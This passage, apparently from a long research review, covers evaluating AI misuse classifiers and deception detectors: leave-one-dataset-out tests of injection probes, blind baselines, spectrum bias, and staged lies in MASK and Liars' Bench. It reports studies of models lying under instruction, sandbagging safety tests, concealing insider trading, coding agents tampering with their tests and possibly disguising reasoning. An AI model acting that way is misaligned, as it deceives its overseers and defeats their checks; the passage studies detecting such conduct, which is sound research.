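Fomin gives the gaps as 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the rounded figures for the smallest model differ by 16.9. Fomin also used LODO accuracy to choose which layer to read in the other three models, so the LODO results for those models may be slightly too high. Cross-validation was a poor guide to both the models' LODO accuracy and their ranking. It ranked Llama last by a very small margin, while LODO ranked it second, well ahead of both Qwen models.

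The averages hide large differences between datasets. On jayavibhav, a mixed set of attacks and harmless prompts, accuracy was 94.5 per cent on the official test set and 69.1 per cent under LODO. On SafeGuard, it fell only from 97.9 to 96.7 per cent. When each dataset was left out of training, the probe caught 91 per cent of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 43 per cent of those in HarmBench. On InjecAgent, a set of injections in the output of software tools, it caught 99 per cent when the language model was Llama and none when it was the smallest Qwen.

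LODO also allows a fairer comparison with detectors trained elsewhere. At a false positive rate of 3 per cent, Meta's LlamaGuard caught 97 per cent of direct harmful requests and the probe caught 64 per cent. For injections hidden in emails and similar material, LlamaGuard caught 27 per cent and the probe caught 60 per cent.

### Whether shortcuts cause the gap

Fomin trained a second classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. With sparse-autoencoder features, it was right 96.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent for guessing. These features re-express a model's activations as a long list of more interpretable signals, few of which are active at once. With the raw activations behind the 0.912, it was right 89.1 per cent of the time. Both representations therefore contained the information needed for a shortcut, but this does not show that the malicious-prompt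 classifier relied on it.

To look for features the classifier did rely on, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full classifier with its weight when one dataset was left out. If a weight of 2 drops to 0.2 without the jayavibhav dataset, the feature retains 10 per cent of its weight, and its usefulness probably depended on that dataset. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if leaving out any one dataset reduced its weight to less than 50 per cent of the original. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts by this rule. A cut-off of 30 per cent would have given 7, and 70 per cent would have given 28.

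Removing all 14 shortcut features barely changed the mean LODO AUC over the mixed datasets, which went from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap, and suggests that other features compensate for the ones removed. This is plausible, since the autoencoder has 131,072 features and many could carry traces of the same dataset. But the experiment gives no positive evidence that shortcuts cause the gap.

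Fomin also tried seven standard remedies:

| Remedy | Change in LODO accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Train against a second network that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give prompts from large datasets less weight, in proportion to size | −1.0 |
| Do the same in proportion to the square root of size | −0.5 |
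| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and benign prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Set 22 shortcut features to zero (Gemma only) | +0.7 |

These changes are in accuracy, so they can't be subtracted from a gap in AUC, but none is large enough to suggest a solution. The second remedy, removing the 16 directions that identify datasets, raised accuracy on one set of email attacks by 21 points and lowered it on InjecAgent by 34, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Some of what identifies a dataset is also evidence of an attack, because an injected command marks a prompt as coming from a collection of injected commands and is also what the classifier should detect. Fomin describes the results as consistent with this overlap, but not as proof that the two signals are causally entangled.

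At least part of the gap could also arise because leaving out a dataset removes its examples of real attacks from training, along with its artefacts. Even a classifier that used no shortcuts would do worse on a kind of attack it had never seen. This mattered in Fomin's results, where accuracy on direct harmful requests fell to 45 per cent when both collections of them were missing from training, compared with 71 per cent when only one was missing at a time. The gap between cross-validation and LODO is good evidence that cross-validation overstates performance on new sources of prompts, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from artefacts.

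### Scores from different classifiers

Under LODO, a held-out dataset with only one class has no AUC, so Fomin pooled the scores from all 17 held-out datasets and calculated a single AUC. But each dataset's scores come from a differently trained classifier, so a score of 0.6 from one may not mean the same as 0.6 from another.

Suppose one classifier scores its held-out positive example 0.9 and its negative example 0.6, and another scores its positive 0.4 and its negative 0.1. Each ranks its own dataset perfectly. But when the data are pooled, the positive scored 0.4 ranks below the negative scored 0.6, so only three of the four positive-negative pairs are in order and the AUC is 0.75. This hardly affects cross-validation, because its five classifiers learn from almost the same mixture of data.

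In Fomin's results, the best threshold for separating malicious from benign prompts ranged from 0.01 on BIPIA to 0.73 on jayavibhav, so some of the 8.4-point gap for Llama may come from combining scores on different scales. A single deployed classifier could have the same problem, though, if its scores tend to be higher on one kind of traffic than on another.

Pooling cannot explain everything, because the AUCs for the six mixed datasets, each calculated from a single classifier, range from 0.994 on SafeGuard to 0.655 on BIPIA. On jayavibhav, a better threshold would have improved the F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, by less than a point, so most of the 25-point fall in accuracy there probably reflects worse ranking. Evaluators who use LODO should report the AUC for each mixed dataset alongside the pooled figure.

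Even a perfect LODO result estimates performance on a new dataset, and a company's live traffic may be unlike any public dataset. Fomin warns that LODO understates the deployment gap when the datasets were built by similar methods, and can err in either direction when they don't represent real traffic. Duplicates also inflate LODO scores. About 10.5 per cent of the prompts were exact copies shared between benign datasets. Fomin says that LODO eliminates this leak, but a prompt that occurs in two datasets stays in the training data when only one is left out. But LODO may be too pessimistic for a company that can train on labelled examples of its own traffic. It also doesn't measure how well a classifier resists attackers who adapt to it.

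### Blind baselines

A more direct way to look for artefacts is to test whether a classifier still succeeds when given only information that should be useless, which is called a blind baseline. Mahoney and Chan's one-byte detector was in effect a blind baseline, and its 45 per cent detection rate exposed the simulation's artefacts.

*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) applied the idea to membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The positives, called members, are texts from the training data. For many large models, nobody outside the developer has a random sample of texts left out of training, so researchers had assembled the negatives, or non-members, afterwards from similar sources. Das and colleagues built classifiers that did not use the model. If members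 and non-members came from the same distribution, those classifiers should have had an AUC of 0.5.

They beat the best published attack on all eight test sets they tried, including these five:

| Test set | What gave the members away | Measure | Best published attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Dates and vocabulary | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Vocabulary | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
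| arXiv, all months against one | Years of cited papers | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| LAION-MI | Characters and short strings | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg | Format of the preface | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |

In WikiMIA, the members were Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and the non-members were pages about events after the start of 2023. Checking only whether the latest date in a text fell before 2023 beat the published attack, with a true positive rate of 52.3 per cent.

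Matching members and non-members by publication date did not solve the problem. The Gutenberg test took both from books published between 1850 and 1910. But Project Gutenberg had changed the preface it adds to each book, so older uploads linked to a page ending in .htm and newer ones to a page ending in .html. Even without the prefaces, the blind baseline had a true positive rate of 16.6 per cent at a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

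LAION-MI, a set of image captions, had an artefact closer to those in simulated data. Its designers machine-translated the non-members into English, then selected captions for which a classifier had difficulty distinguishing members from non-members on average. A few members still contained Russian letters or unusual spaces that the translation system never produced. Even such rare artefacts can greatly affect the results of a test that measures confident detections at a very low false positive rate (FPR).

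If a blind baseline succeeds, a classifier can pass the test without the ability it is meant to measure. The published attacks may have used the same clues, though Das and colleagues say only that nobody can rule this out. On some of the other test sets, the baseline won narrowly, by 0.799 to 0.796 in one case. Even a narrow win points to a flawed test, because a blind baseline would score 0.5 on a sound one.

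Das and colleagues recommend replacing these test sets with ones in which a random draw decides which texts are members. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, found that even a random split can fail on a small scale. They divided one blogger's posts at random, trained a model on one part, and used two other parts to test a method for detecting whether a whole dataset was in the training data. The method gave a false positive in all five versions of the test. Each post had its own topic and vocabulary, so the random groups still differed slightly, and a small text classifier could tell them apart with an AUC between 0.52 and 0.59.

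Zhao and colleagues also studied the kind of difference that arises when one class is synthetic. They had GPT-4 paraphrase a set of texts, then tested how well classifiers could separate the paraphrases from the originals. A classifier that only counted words had an AUC of 0.76, partly because GPT-4 overused words such as "remarkable" and "moreover". A small neural network with the GPT-2 design, which could also learn from word order and style, reached 0.99. An evaluator who tried only word counts would have badly underestimated the artefact, so a weak baseline's failure to separate the classes is not good evidence that a test set is clean.

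They solved this by treating the blind baseline as the score to beat. They trained one classifier on the text alone and another on the text plus signals from the model under investigation, and counted only the second classifier's advantage as evidence of membership. This works only if the text classifier is strong enough, because a difference in style that it misses but the model's signals reflect will look like evidence of membership.

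Blind baselines need more care with misuse classifiers because the words of a request are legitimate evidence. A word-counting classifier that does well on bomb-making requests may just have learned the word "detonator". The baseline should use only information that has no bearing on harm, such as length, punctuation, line breaks or the system prompt, which is the operator's standing instruction to the model. In Fomin's collection, about 10,000 attempts to extract a password share one system prompt, which tells the model to keep a secret. A baseline using only the system prompt could flag all of them.

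## Easy cases and staged positives

A test set on which every blind baseline fails can still give a misleading AUC, because its cases may be easier to tell apart than those in deployment. For example, a fraud classifier may easily distinguish purchases on a stolen card from grocery shopping, but not from an honest customer's spending abroad. Its AUC then depends on how many honest travellers the evaluator includes.

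### AUC as an average over kinds of case

Suppose the negatives come in several kinds, and a share w₁ of them are of kind 1, w₂ of kind 2, and so on. Let AUC₁ be the AUC the classifier would have if every negative were of kind 1. Now draw a positive and a negative at random. The negative is of kind 1 with probability w₁, and in that case the positive outscores it with probability AUC₁. Adding up all the kinds gives

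AUC = w₁ × AUC₁ + w₂ × AUC₂ + …

A classifier might have an AUC of 0.99 against easy negatives and 0.65 against hard ones. If 5 per cent of the negatives in a test set are hard, its overall AUC is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.65, or 0.97. If 60 per cent are hard, it is 0.79. The classifier and the positives are the same in both tests, and neither test contains an artefact.

A test with few hard negatives is also a poor measure of how well the classifier handles them. If this classifier did no better than chance on hard negatives, its AUC against them would be 0.5, but its AUC on the test with 5 per cent hard negatives would still be 0.97.

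Positives vary in difficulty too, so the full calculation averages over every combination. Suppose a classifier has these AUCs:

| | Ordinary negatives | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Blatant positives | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Subtle positives | 0.94 | 0.61 |

In a test set where 90 per cent of the positives are blatant and 90 per cent of the negatives are ordinary, 81 per cent of the positive-negative pairs match a blatant positive with an ordinary negative (the top left cell), and the AUC is 0.97. If half of each class is difficult in deployment, the AUC falls to 0.85.

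If an evaluator reports all four numbers, readers can recalculate the AUC for their own mix of cases. The recalculation works only if the same classifier scored every example, and it can't cover kinds of cases missing from the test set. Evaluators often leave out difficult cases unintentionally, for example by discarding ambiguous examples or testing a cyber-misuse classifier without defensive security questions.

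### Spectrum bias in medicine

Medical researchers call this problem spectrum bias, an idea that goes back to Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978). The spectrum is the range of people in a study, from mild to severe illness among the patients and from good health to similar diseases among the controls. A study that evaluates a test on obviously ill patients and healthy volunteers has a narrow spectrum. In a clinic, doctors use the test on people whose diagnosis is in doubt, including some with early disease and some with a different illness that causes the same symptoms.

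Lijmer and colleagues (1999) and Rutjes and colleagues (2006) measured how weaknesses in study design affect estimates of accuracy. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that both teams compared studies with and without a particular weakness, using the relative diagnostic odds ratio. The diagnostic odds ratio is the odds that a test flags someone with the disease, divided by the odds that it flags someone without it. The relative ratio is the diagnostic odds ratio from studies with the weakness, divided by the one from studies without it. A value above one means that the weakness made the test look better.

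A test with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.20 has a diagnostic odds ratio of 16. If comparing clear cases with healthy controls tripled that to 48, the TPR might be 0.87 and the FPR 0.13. With normally distributed scores of equal spread, the AUC would rise from 0.88 to 0.95. A bias that raises both the TPR and the FPR can leave the relative ratio unchanged, because the two effects cancel. This may be why neither study detected a significant effect for some weaknesses.

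A meta-analysis of a sepsis marker, *Accuracy of Presepsin in Sepsis Diagnosis*, gives the comparison in AUC. Six trials had controls that included both healthy people and patients with inflammation but no infection, and their pooled AUC was 0.90. Four trials had no healthy controls, and their pooled AUC was 0.85. The meta-analysis describes these results as similar and reports no test of the difference, but the confidence intervals (0.88 to 0.92 and 0.82 to 0.88) overlap only at 0.88. By the mixture formula, a gap of this size would appear if a third of the controls were healthy and the marker ranked all of them below the patients with sepsis. Other differences between the two sets of trials could also explain the gap.

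Healthy controls do not always inflate the results. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis*, a review of AI systems that detect dying bone in the hip, the AUC was 0.96 in eight studies with healthy controls and 0.97 in four studies whose controls had other diseases. A patient with another disease is a hard negative only if the classifier tends to confuse the two diseases. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* found no material change in accuracy after excluding four studies that had enrolled people not suspected of having the disease. However, only five studies remained, and the confidence interval for sensitivity was 0.59 to 0.92, so the comparison could have missed a large effect.

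### Two faults in staged positives

When people or AI systems act out the positives, the cases can be mislabeled as well as too easy. Suppose a company tests an insider-threat detector by asking a volunteer to steal some files. The volunteer copies them all in one evening because there is no penalty for getting caught. This is a correctly labeled positive, but it is easier to detect than a thief who takes a few files a week. Another volunteer, told to act suspiciously, works late and opens unfamiliar folders but takes nothing. The evaluator labels this a positive although no theft took place.

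Easy positives raise the AUC as the mixture formula describes, but negatives mislabelled as positives can raise or lower it. Suppose a classifier's true AUC is 0.95, but 20 per cent of the labelled positives are really negatives. If these score like other negatives, each outscores a random negative half the time, and the measured AUC falls to 0.86. If the fake thieves are so conspicuous that they outscore 99 per cent of the negatives, the measured AUC rises to 0.96.

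Negatives can have wrong labels too. If a share e of the labelled positives are really negatives, a share f of the labelled negatives are really positives, and the mislabelled examples are otherwise typical of their true class, then

measured AUC = ½ + (1 − e − f) × (true AUC − ½)

With a true AUC of 0.95, e = 0.1 and f = 0.2, the measured AUC is about 0.82.

Adding subtle positives, or giving them more weight, corrects for easy cases but does not fix wrong labels. To fix those, the evaluator has to find out what the volunteer actually did. If the volunteer is a language model and the offence is deception, the evaluator may also have to find out what the model believed.

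### Lies told on instruction

A deception detector is a classifier that flags when a language model is trying to deceive someone. Nobody has a large collection of examples of capable models deceiving people for their own ends, so researchers mostly get models to lie by telling them to, putting them under pressure, or training them to.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on pairs of examples that contained the same factual statement but different system prompts. One prompt told the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other told it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers supplied the statement instead of letting the model write it, and they dropped its last five tokens (word pieces), so the probe saw "The blue whale is the..." before the sentence became true or false. The two classes then differed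 only in the instruction, and the researchers hoped the probe would learn to recognise an intention to deceive.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also tested the probe on more elaborate scenarios, such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on a safety test (sandbagging). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the AUC on these scenarios as above 0.96. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported a TPR of at least 96 per cent at an FPR of 1 per cent. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work in *Did you lie?* (2026) and found an apparent error in how the released code set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the TPR to 73 per cent but did not change the AUC.

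Natarajan and colleagues tried the same design on Google's Gemma 2 9B with ten test sets. They also trained probes with other pairs of system prompts, each describing a particular kind of deception, such as concealment or bluffing. Some of the results were:

| Test set | AUC, original prompts | AUC, best specialised prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
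| MASK, doubling down | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Mean of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

In the convincing game, the model is told to persuade the user of something false about itself. MASK is a benchmark that pressures models to lie. An evaluator who used only the convincing game and MASK's disinformation set would have reported a mean AUC of 0.91 for the original probe instead of 0.69. The right-hand column is optimistic because the researchers picked the best prompts for each test set after seeing the results. The best single probe, chosen on separate examples, averaged 0.721.

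Across 2,000 probes, the choice of system prompts accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in AUC, and the choice of factual statements for less than 3 per cent. The way researchers staged a lie therefore affected AUC far more than the lie's subject did. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset reached an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the activations contained something that separated the classes, although some of it could have been an artefact of the dataset.

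### Liars' Bench

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) is a larger attempt to cover different kinds of lie, with 72,863 responses from four language models in seven datasets. It counts a statement as a lie if the model believes it is false, and takes the model's belief to be whatever it consistently asserts when it has no reason to lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes one dataset, for example, in which a reply is a lie only if the system prompt told the model to deceive and the model gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. This rule keeps honest mistakes out of the positives.

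Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested probes on four of the datasets with the model Mistral-Small-3.1-24B:

| Dataset | What the model lies about | AUC, trained on other data | AUC, trained on same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | Itself | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Gender secret | Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Harm-pressure choice | The answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.75 |
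| Harm-pressure knowledge report | Whether it knows the answer | 0.14 | 0.94 |

The two columns differ in more than training data, because the probes on the right read the model's activations after a follow-up question about whether it had been deceptive. But the probe on the left still performed badly when it read a deeper layer, with an AUC of 0.13 on the knowledge reports.

An AUC of 0.14 means that the probe usually scores honest answers higher than lies. Reversing its scores would give 0.86, but an operator would not know to do this without labelled lies of this kind. Reversing the scores would also ruin the probe's results on the convincing game.

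In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the knowledge reports. On Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, 125 of the 139 lies were denials, in which the model claimed not to know something it had been able to answer elsewhere. A detector that checked only whether a reply denied knowledge would have an AUC of 0.916. These figures imply that about 7 per cent of the honest replies were also denials.

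This makes the knowledge reports a real example of the mixture formula. The wording check has an AUC of 0.95 against honest replies that admit knowledge, but 0.45 against honest denials, which look exactly like most of the lies. If half of the honest replies were denials, its AUC would be 0.70. A chatbot that is regularly asked questions it can't answer will produce many honest denials, so the AUC of 0.916 is a poor guide to how the check would perform in use.

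Al Zami and colleagues compared only replies that read "I do not know the answer," 78 of them lies and 112 honest, so that detectors could not rely on differences in wording. They tested three detectors built by having a model play honest and deceptive characters. On Llama, none of the three did better than directions chosen at random in the model's activations. Another detector, built from the difference between questions the model could answer and questions nobody could, separated the lies from the honest replies clearly on two language models, narrowly on a third and not at all on the fourth.

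Classifiers that detect deception in human writing have a similar problem. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) tested classifiers on arguments that counted as deceptive if the writers didn't believe them, whether or not they were true. Many of the classifiers had done well on other datasets but fell to near chance on this one. Language models judging the same texts tended to treat factual correctness as a sign of honesty, which fails when a writer argues insincerely for something true.

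### Whether the model is deceiving anyone

Even a subtle falsehood is no use as a positive example if the model isn't lying. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They focus on strategic deception, in which an AI system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. To label an example, an evaluator needs to know what the system believes and what it is trying to do.

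Some deceptive behaviour may be only a reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out may have learned that whining leads to the garden, without thinking about what its owner believes. Researchers could test this by checking whether the dog changes tactics when the owner is sceptical. A language model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably isn't trying to mislead her either. A harder case is a model that was trained to summarise loan applications, rewarded for favouring certain nationalities and penalised for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. This could be a plan to fool its monitor or a habit of phrasing. Smith and colleagues expect it is a habit, but say that finding out would take further investigation.

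Role-play causes a different ambiguity. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but it narrated its own posture and facial expression, as if writing a story. MASK would count this as dishonest, although an author who writes dialogue for a liar is not lying to the reader. When asked directly, the larger and newer Google models mostly rated MASK's system prompts as unlikely in real use, and Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. The question may have made the model more likely to give such answers, so they don't show what it assumed while answering the President.

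The insider trading scenario has the same problem, because the model plays a trading bot called Alpha with an elaborate backstory. An AUC above 0.96 there could mean that the probe detects deception, or only that it detects a model playing a deceptive character.

An early version of the harm-pressure data in Liars' Bench gave models a more natural reason to lie. The user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that the right answer would help build a bioweapon, and demanded a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so deliberately. Since Gemma disclosed the lie, it was hardly trying to deceive the user, and the wrong letter may have been a way to refuse while following the format instruction. Other models may respond differently, and Kretschmar and colleagues have since made the prompts less heavy-handed.

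A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it kept claiming to be Qwen even after they told it to stop role-playing. When they instead told it to "Pretend you are Qwen", the same request brought it back to its own identity. Gemini may therefore have been sincere in the first case. The researchers based their experiment on the convincing game, but their prompts stated the new identity as fact, while the convincing game asks the model to persuade the user, so a sincere change of belief is less likely in the game's original dataset.

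Negatives can be mislabelled too. In another MASK scenario, a visitor to a church with a rodent infestation asks whether the staff know about it. The model admitted that they did, then invented a pest control company and claimed that the animals stayed well away from the sanctuary. MASK checks only whether the staff know about the rodents, so it labelled the reply honest. A language model that read whole transcripts often disagreed with MASK's labels in this way. Smith and colleagues point out that this matters less for MASK's original purpose of comparing how often different models lie.

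### Ways around the labelling problem

Smith and colleagues considered five ways around these difficulties and found none sufficient. One, used in Liars' Bench, is to detect statements the model knows to be false, whatever its intention. Known falsehoods are easier to produce than strategic deception, but the evaluator still has to establish what the model believed, and it isn't clear whether a line of fiction counts as a falsehood.

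Another way to label examples is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. If the model writes that it intends to deceive the user, the label is usually correct. But any deception the model doesn't write down will be labeled negative, so the test can't distinguish a deception detector from a detector of written plans to deceive. More capable models may need to write less of their reasoning, or may learn to disguise it.

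Researchers can also train a model to hold a belief and hide it. But training shapes behaviour more directly than belief, so the model may learn only another reflex, and it sometimes doesn't adopt the belief if the belief is implausible. If the training also teaches the model never to admit the belief, researchers can't use the simplest check, which is to ask the model about it.

Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about studying models that act as well as talk, such as coding agents that tamper with their own tests. An agent's actions can contradict its statements, which is better evidence of a lie than two contradictory statements. But behaviour in natural settings has more possible explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically there.

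The last option is to hope that detectors trained on simple lies will work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues accept that they may, but argue that nobody can confirm this without some clear examples of strategic deception, and that an AI company would want confirmation before pausing a deployment on a detector's evidence.

They also suggest a test that doesn't require labels for individual statements. Two equally capable models play a game that rewards lying, and one of them gets a lie detector. If the detector works, that player should win more than half the time. The detector could succeed by learning who has a reason to lie in that particular game, so the test would have to cover several games.

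The existing AUCs still have some value despite these arguments, because a detector that recognises lies told on instruction may help an auditor find some kinds of misbehaviour. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, call this the weak hope for lie detectors. The strong hope is that a detector can show with high confidence what a model believes. An AUC from staged lies is reasonable evidence for the weak hope, but the strong hope depends on the labels that Smith and colleagues question.

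### Prompted lies and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues tried to build positive examples with better labels. They trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender or a habit of inventing academic citations. Each model's reasoning discussed the hidden behaviour, but its answer denied it. The researchers discarded responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.

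They also checked whether some of the beliefs affected other tasks. A model that believes its user is a woman should choose feminine forms when it translates "I went to the bakery" into French. Across such tasks, the versions of the two base models used the intended gender in 60 and 78 per cent of cases. A model from Liars' Bench, trained to believe that the user is male, did so in 49 per cent. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of earlier models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

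They then compared three detectors on the trained models and on ordinary prompted lies. The first used the design of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, the second was a probe on the model's activations as it answered "did you lie?", and the third used the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions.

| Detector | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill design | 0.91 | 0.75 |
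| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The detector with the highest AUC on prompted lies had the lowest AUC on lies that models were trained to tell. But the trained models also told different kinds of lie, so the subject of the lies, rather than the training, could explain the drop. To test this, the researchers used system prompts to make models hide the user's gender without training them to. The Goldowsky-Dill design and the unrelated questions did poorly on these prompted lies too, which suggests that they detect this kind of lie poorly whether it is prompted or trained. The "did you lie?" probe had an AUC of 0.90 to 0.93 on the same prompted lies, so training probably explains its drop.

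Keeping only lies that showed in the model's reasoning gave the researchers better labels, but the test therefore excludes lies that leave no such trace and favours any detector that reads the reasoning. A language model that read the reasoning had the highest balanced accuracy (the average of the TPR and one minus the FPR), at 0.82. Cooney and colleagues attribute part of that result to how they chose the examples.

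### Where instructed examples mislead most

Staging affects some behaviours more than others. Kirch and colleagues (2026) studied probes trained on instructed rather than spontaneous behaviour. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) reports that the effect varied greatly, and that the way researchers generated the data mattered most for behaviours defined by the intention behind a response rather than its surface form. Deception is an extreme case, since "I do not know the answer" can be a lie or the truth.

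Checkervarty's own experiments suggest one reason for the difference. They covered three tasks: recognising high-stakes conversations, recognising replies that could lead to someone's injury, and recognising replies that follow the user's instructions, which Checkervarty compares to the intention-based behaviours. Each task involved several kinds of conversation. Probes trained on one kind and tested on the others had these typical AUCs:

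| What the probe recognises | Generated conversations | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful replies | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Replies that follow instructions | 0.80 | 0.59 |

High-stakes medical conversations share many features with other high-stakes conversations, and much of this similarity is visible in the text. A reply can fail to follow instructions by refusing, drifting off the subject or contradicting a document, and a probe trained to detect one of these failures may not detect another. This difference may help explain why McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes probes, trained entirely on examples from GPT-4o, generalised well to outside datasets, while probes trained on one kind of lie often failed on other kinds.

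## Sampling error in small test sets

Even if a simulation matched deployment perfectly, an evaluator who drew a second test set from it would get a slightly different AUC. The difference is negligible with thousands of independent examples. But many simulated test sets contain few positives, or a large number of variations on a few examples.

### The standard error of an AUC

The standard error is the typical gap between the AUC on one test set and the AUC the classifier would have on unlimited examples from the same source. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave a formula for it that evaluators still use:

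SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n⁺ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n⁻ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n⁺n⁻)

A is the AUC, and n⁺ and n⁻ are the numbers of positives and negatives. Q₁ is the chance that two random positives both outscore the same random negative. Q₂ is the chance that one random positive outscores two random negatives.

If all the positive-negative pairs were independent, the first term would be enough, because A(1 − A)/(n⁺n⁻) is the usual variance of a proportion. But one negative with an unusually high score puts many pairs in the wrong order at once. Q₁ − A² measures how much two pairs that share a negative tend to be both right or both wrong in their ordering, and Q₂ − A² does the same for two pairs that share a positive.

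Hanley and McNeil found that the shape of the score distributions makes little difference to the result, so they suggested the shortcut formulas Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A), which are exact for exponential scores. For an AUC of 0.90, these are 0.818 and 0.853. The standard error is then about 0.051 with 20 positives and 20 negatives, and about 0.016 with 200 of each. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives 95 per cent intervals of 0.80 to 1.00 and 0.87 to 0.93.

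Extra negatives cannot make up for a shortage of positives. With 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, the standard error is still 0.046 by the shortcut. It would be 0.034 if the scores in both classes were normal with equal spread. Blume (2009) warns in *Bounding Sample Size Projections for the Area Under a ROC Curve* that planned sample sizes are very sensitive to two correlations of this kind, which are hard to estimate in advance.

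DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*, estimated the variance of the AUC without assuming a shape for the score distributions. Their method finds the share of negatives that each positive outscores, and the share of positives that outscore each negative. The estimate is the variance of the first set of shares divided by the number of positives, n⁺, plus the variance of the second set divided by the number of negatives, n⁻. *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2018) compares this formula with other methods. In the toy test set with three positives and four negatives, the shares are 1, ¾, ¾ for the positives and ⅓, 1, 1, 1 for the negatives, which gives an AUC of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.19.

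The two methods usually agree. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared them on 40 tests of a program that predicts which molecules will bind to a protein, and found a close match. The two largest disagreements came from tests with only eight and sixteen positives.

A third option is the bootstrap. The evaluator draws a new test set of the same size from the old one, with replacement, and recalculates the AUC. After a thousand repeats, the middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval.

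These methods also show how large a test set needs to be. According to *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies* (2022), a classifier with a true AUC of 0.90 needs 412 test cases, half of them positive, for an 80 per cent chance that the lower limit will be above 0.85. Comparing two classifiers takes more cases. Hanley and McNeil calculated that an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between AUCs of 0.825 and 0.90 requires 176 positives and 176 negatives for each classifier. Testing both classifiers on the same cases reduces the number needed, because the two AUCs then share much of their error.

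### Intervals near 1

For the toy test set, the normal-approximation interval for the AUC runs from 0.47 to 1.20, although an AUC cannot exceed 1. When the true AUC is high, estimates can fall far below it but only slightly above it, so a symmetric interval fits their distribution badly.

Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014), in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve*, measured the consequences in simulated studies. With 40 cases in total and a true AUC of about 0.9, three common types of 95 per cent interval contained the true value only 88 to 90 per cent of the time. An interval based on the logit contained it much more reliably. This method calculates a normal interval for log(A/(1 − A)), where A is the AUC, and converts the two ends back to AUC values. For 20 positives and 20 negatives, it gives an interval of 0.75 to 0.96 instead of 0.80 to 1.00.

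Kottas and colleagues also tested a simpler interval that uses only the AUC and the total number of cases. It worked when the classes were about equal in size, but its typical coverage fell to 76 per cent when one class was nine times as large as the other. The total size of a test set is therefore a poor guide to its precision when positives are scarce. Normal intervals can still work with few positives, however. *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* describes work by Engelmann and colleagues on credit scores, in which normal and bootstrap intervals were similar and covered the true value with only ten defaulting borrowers.

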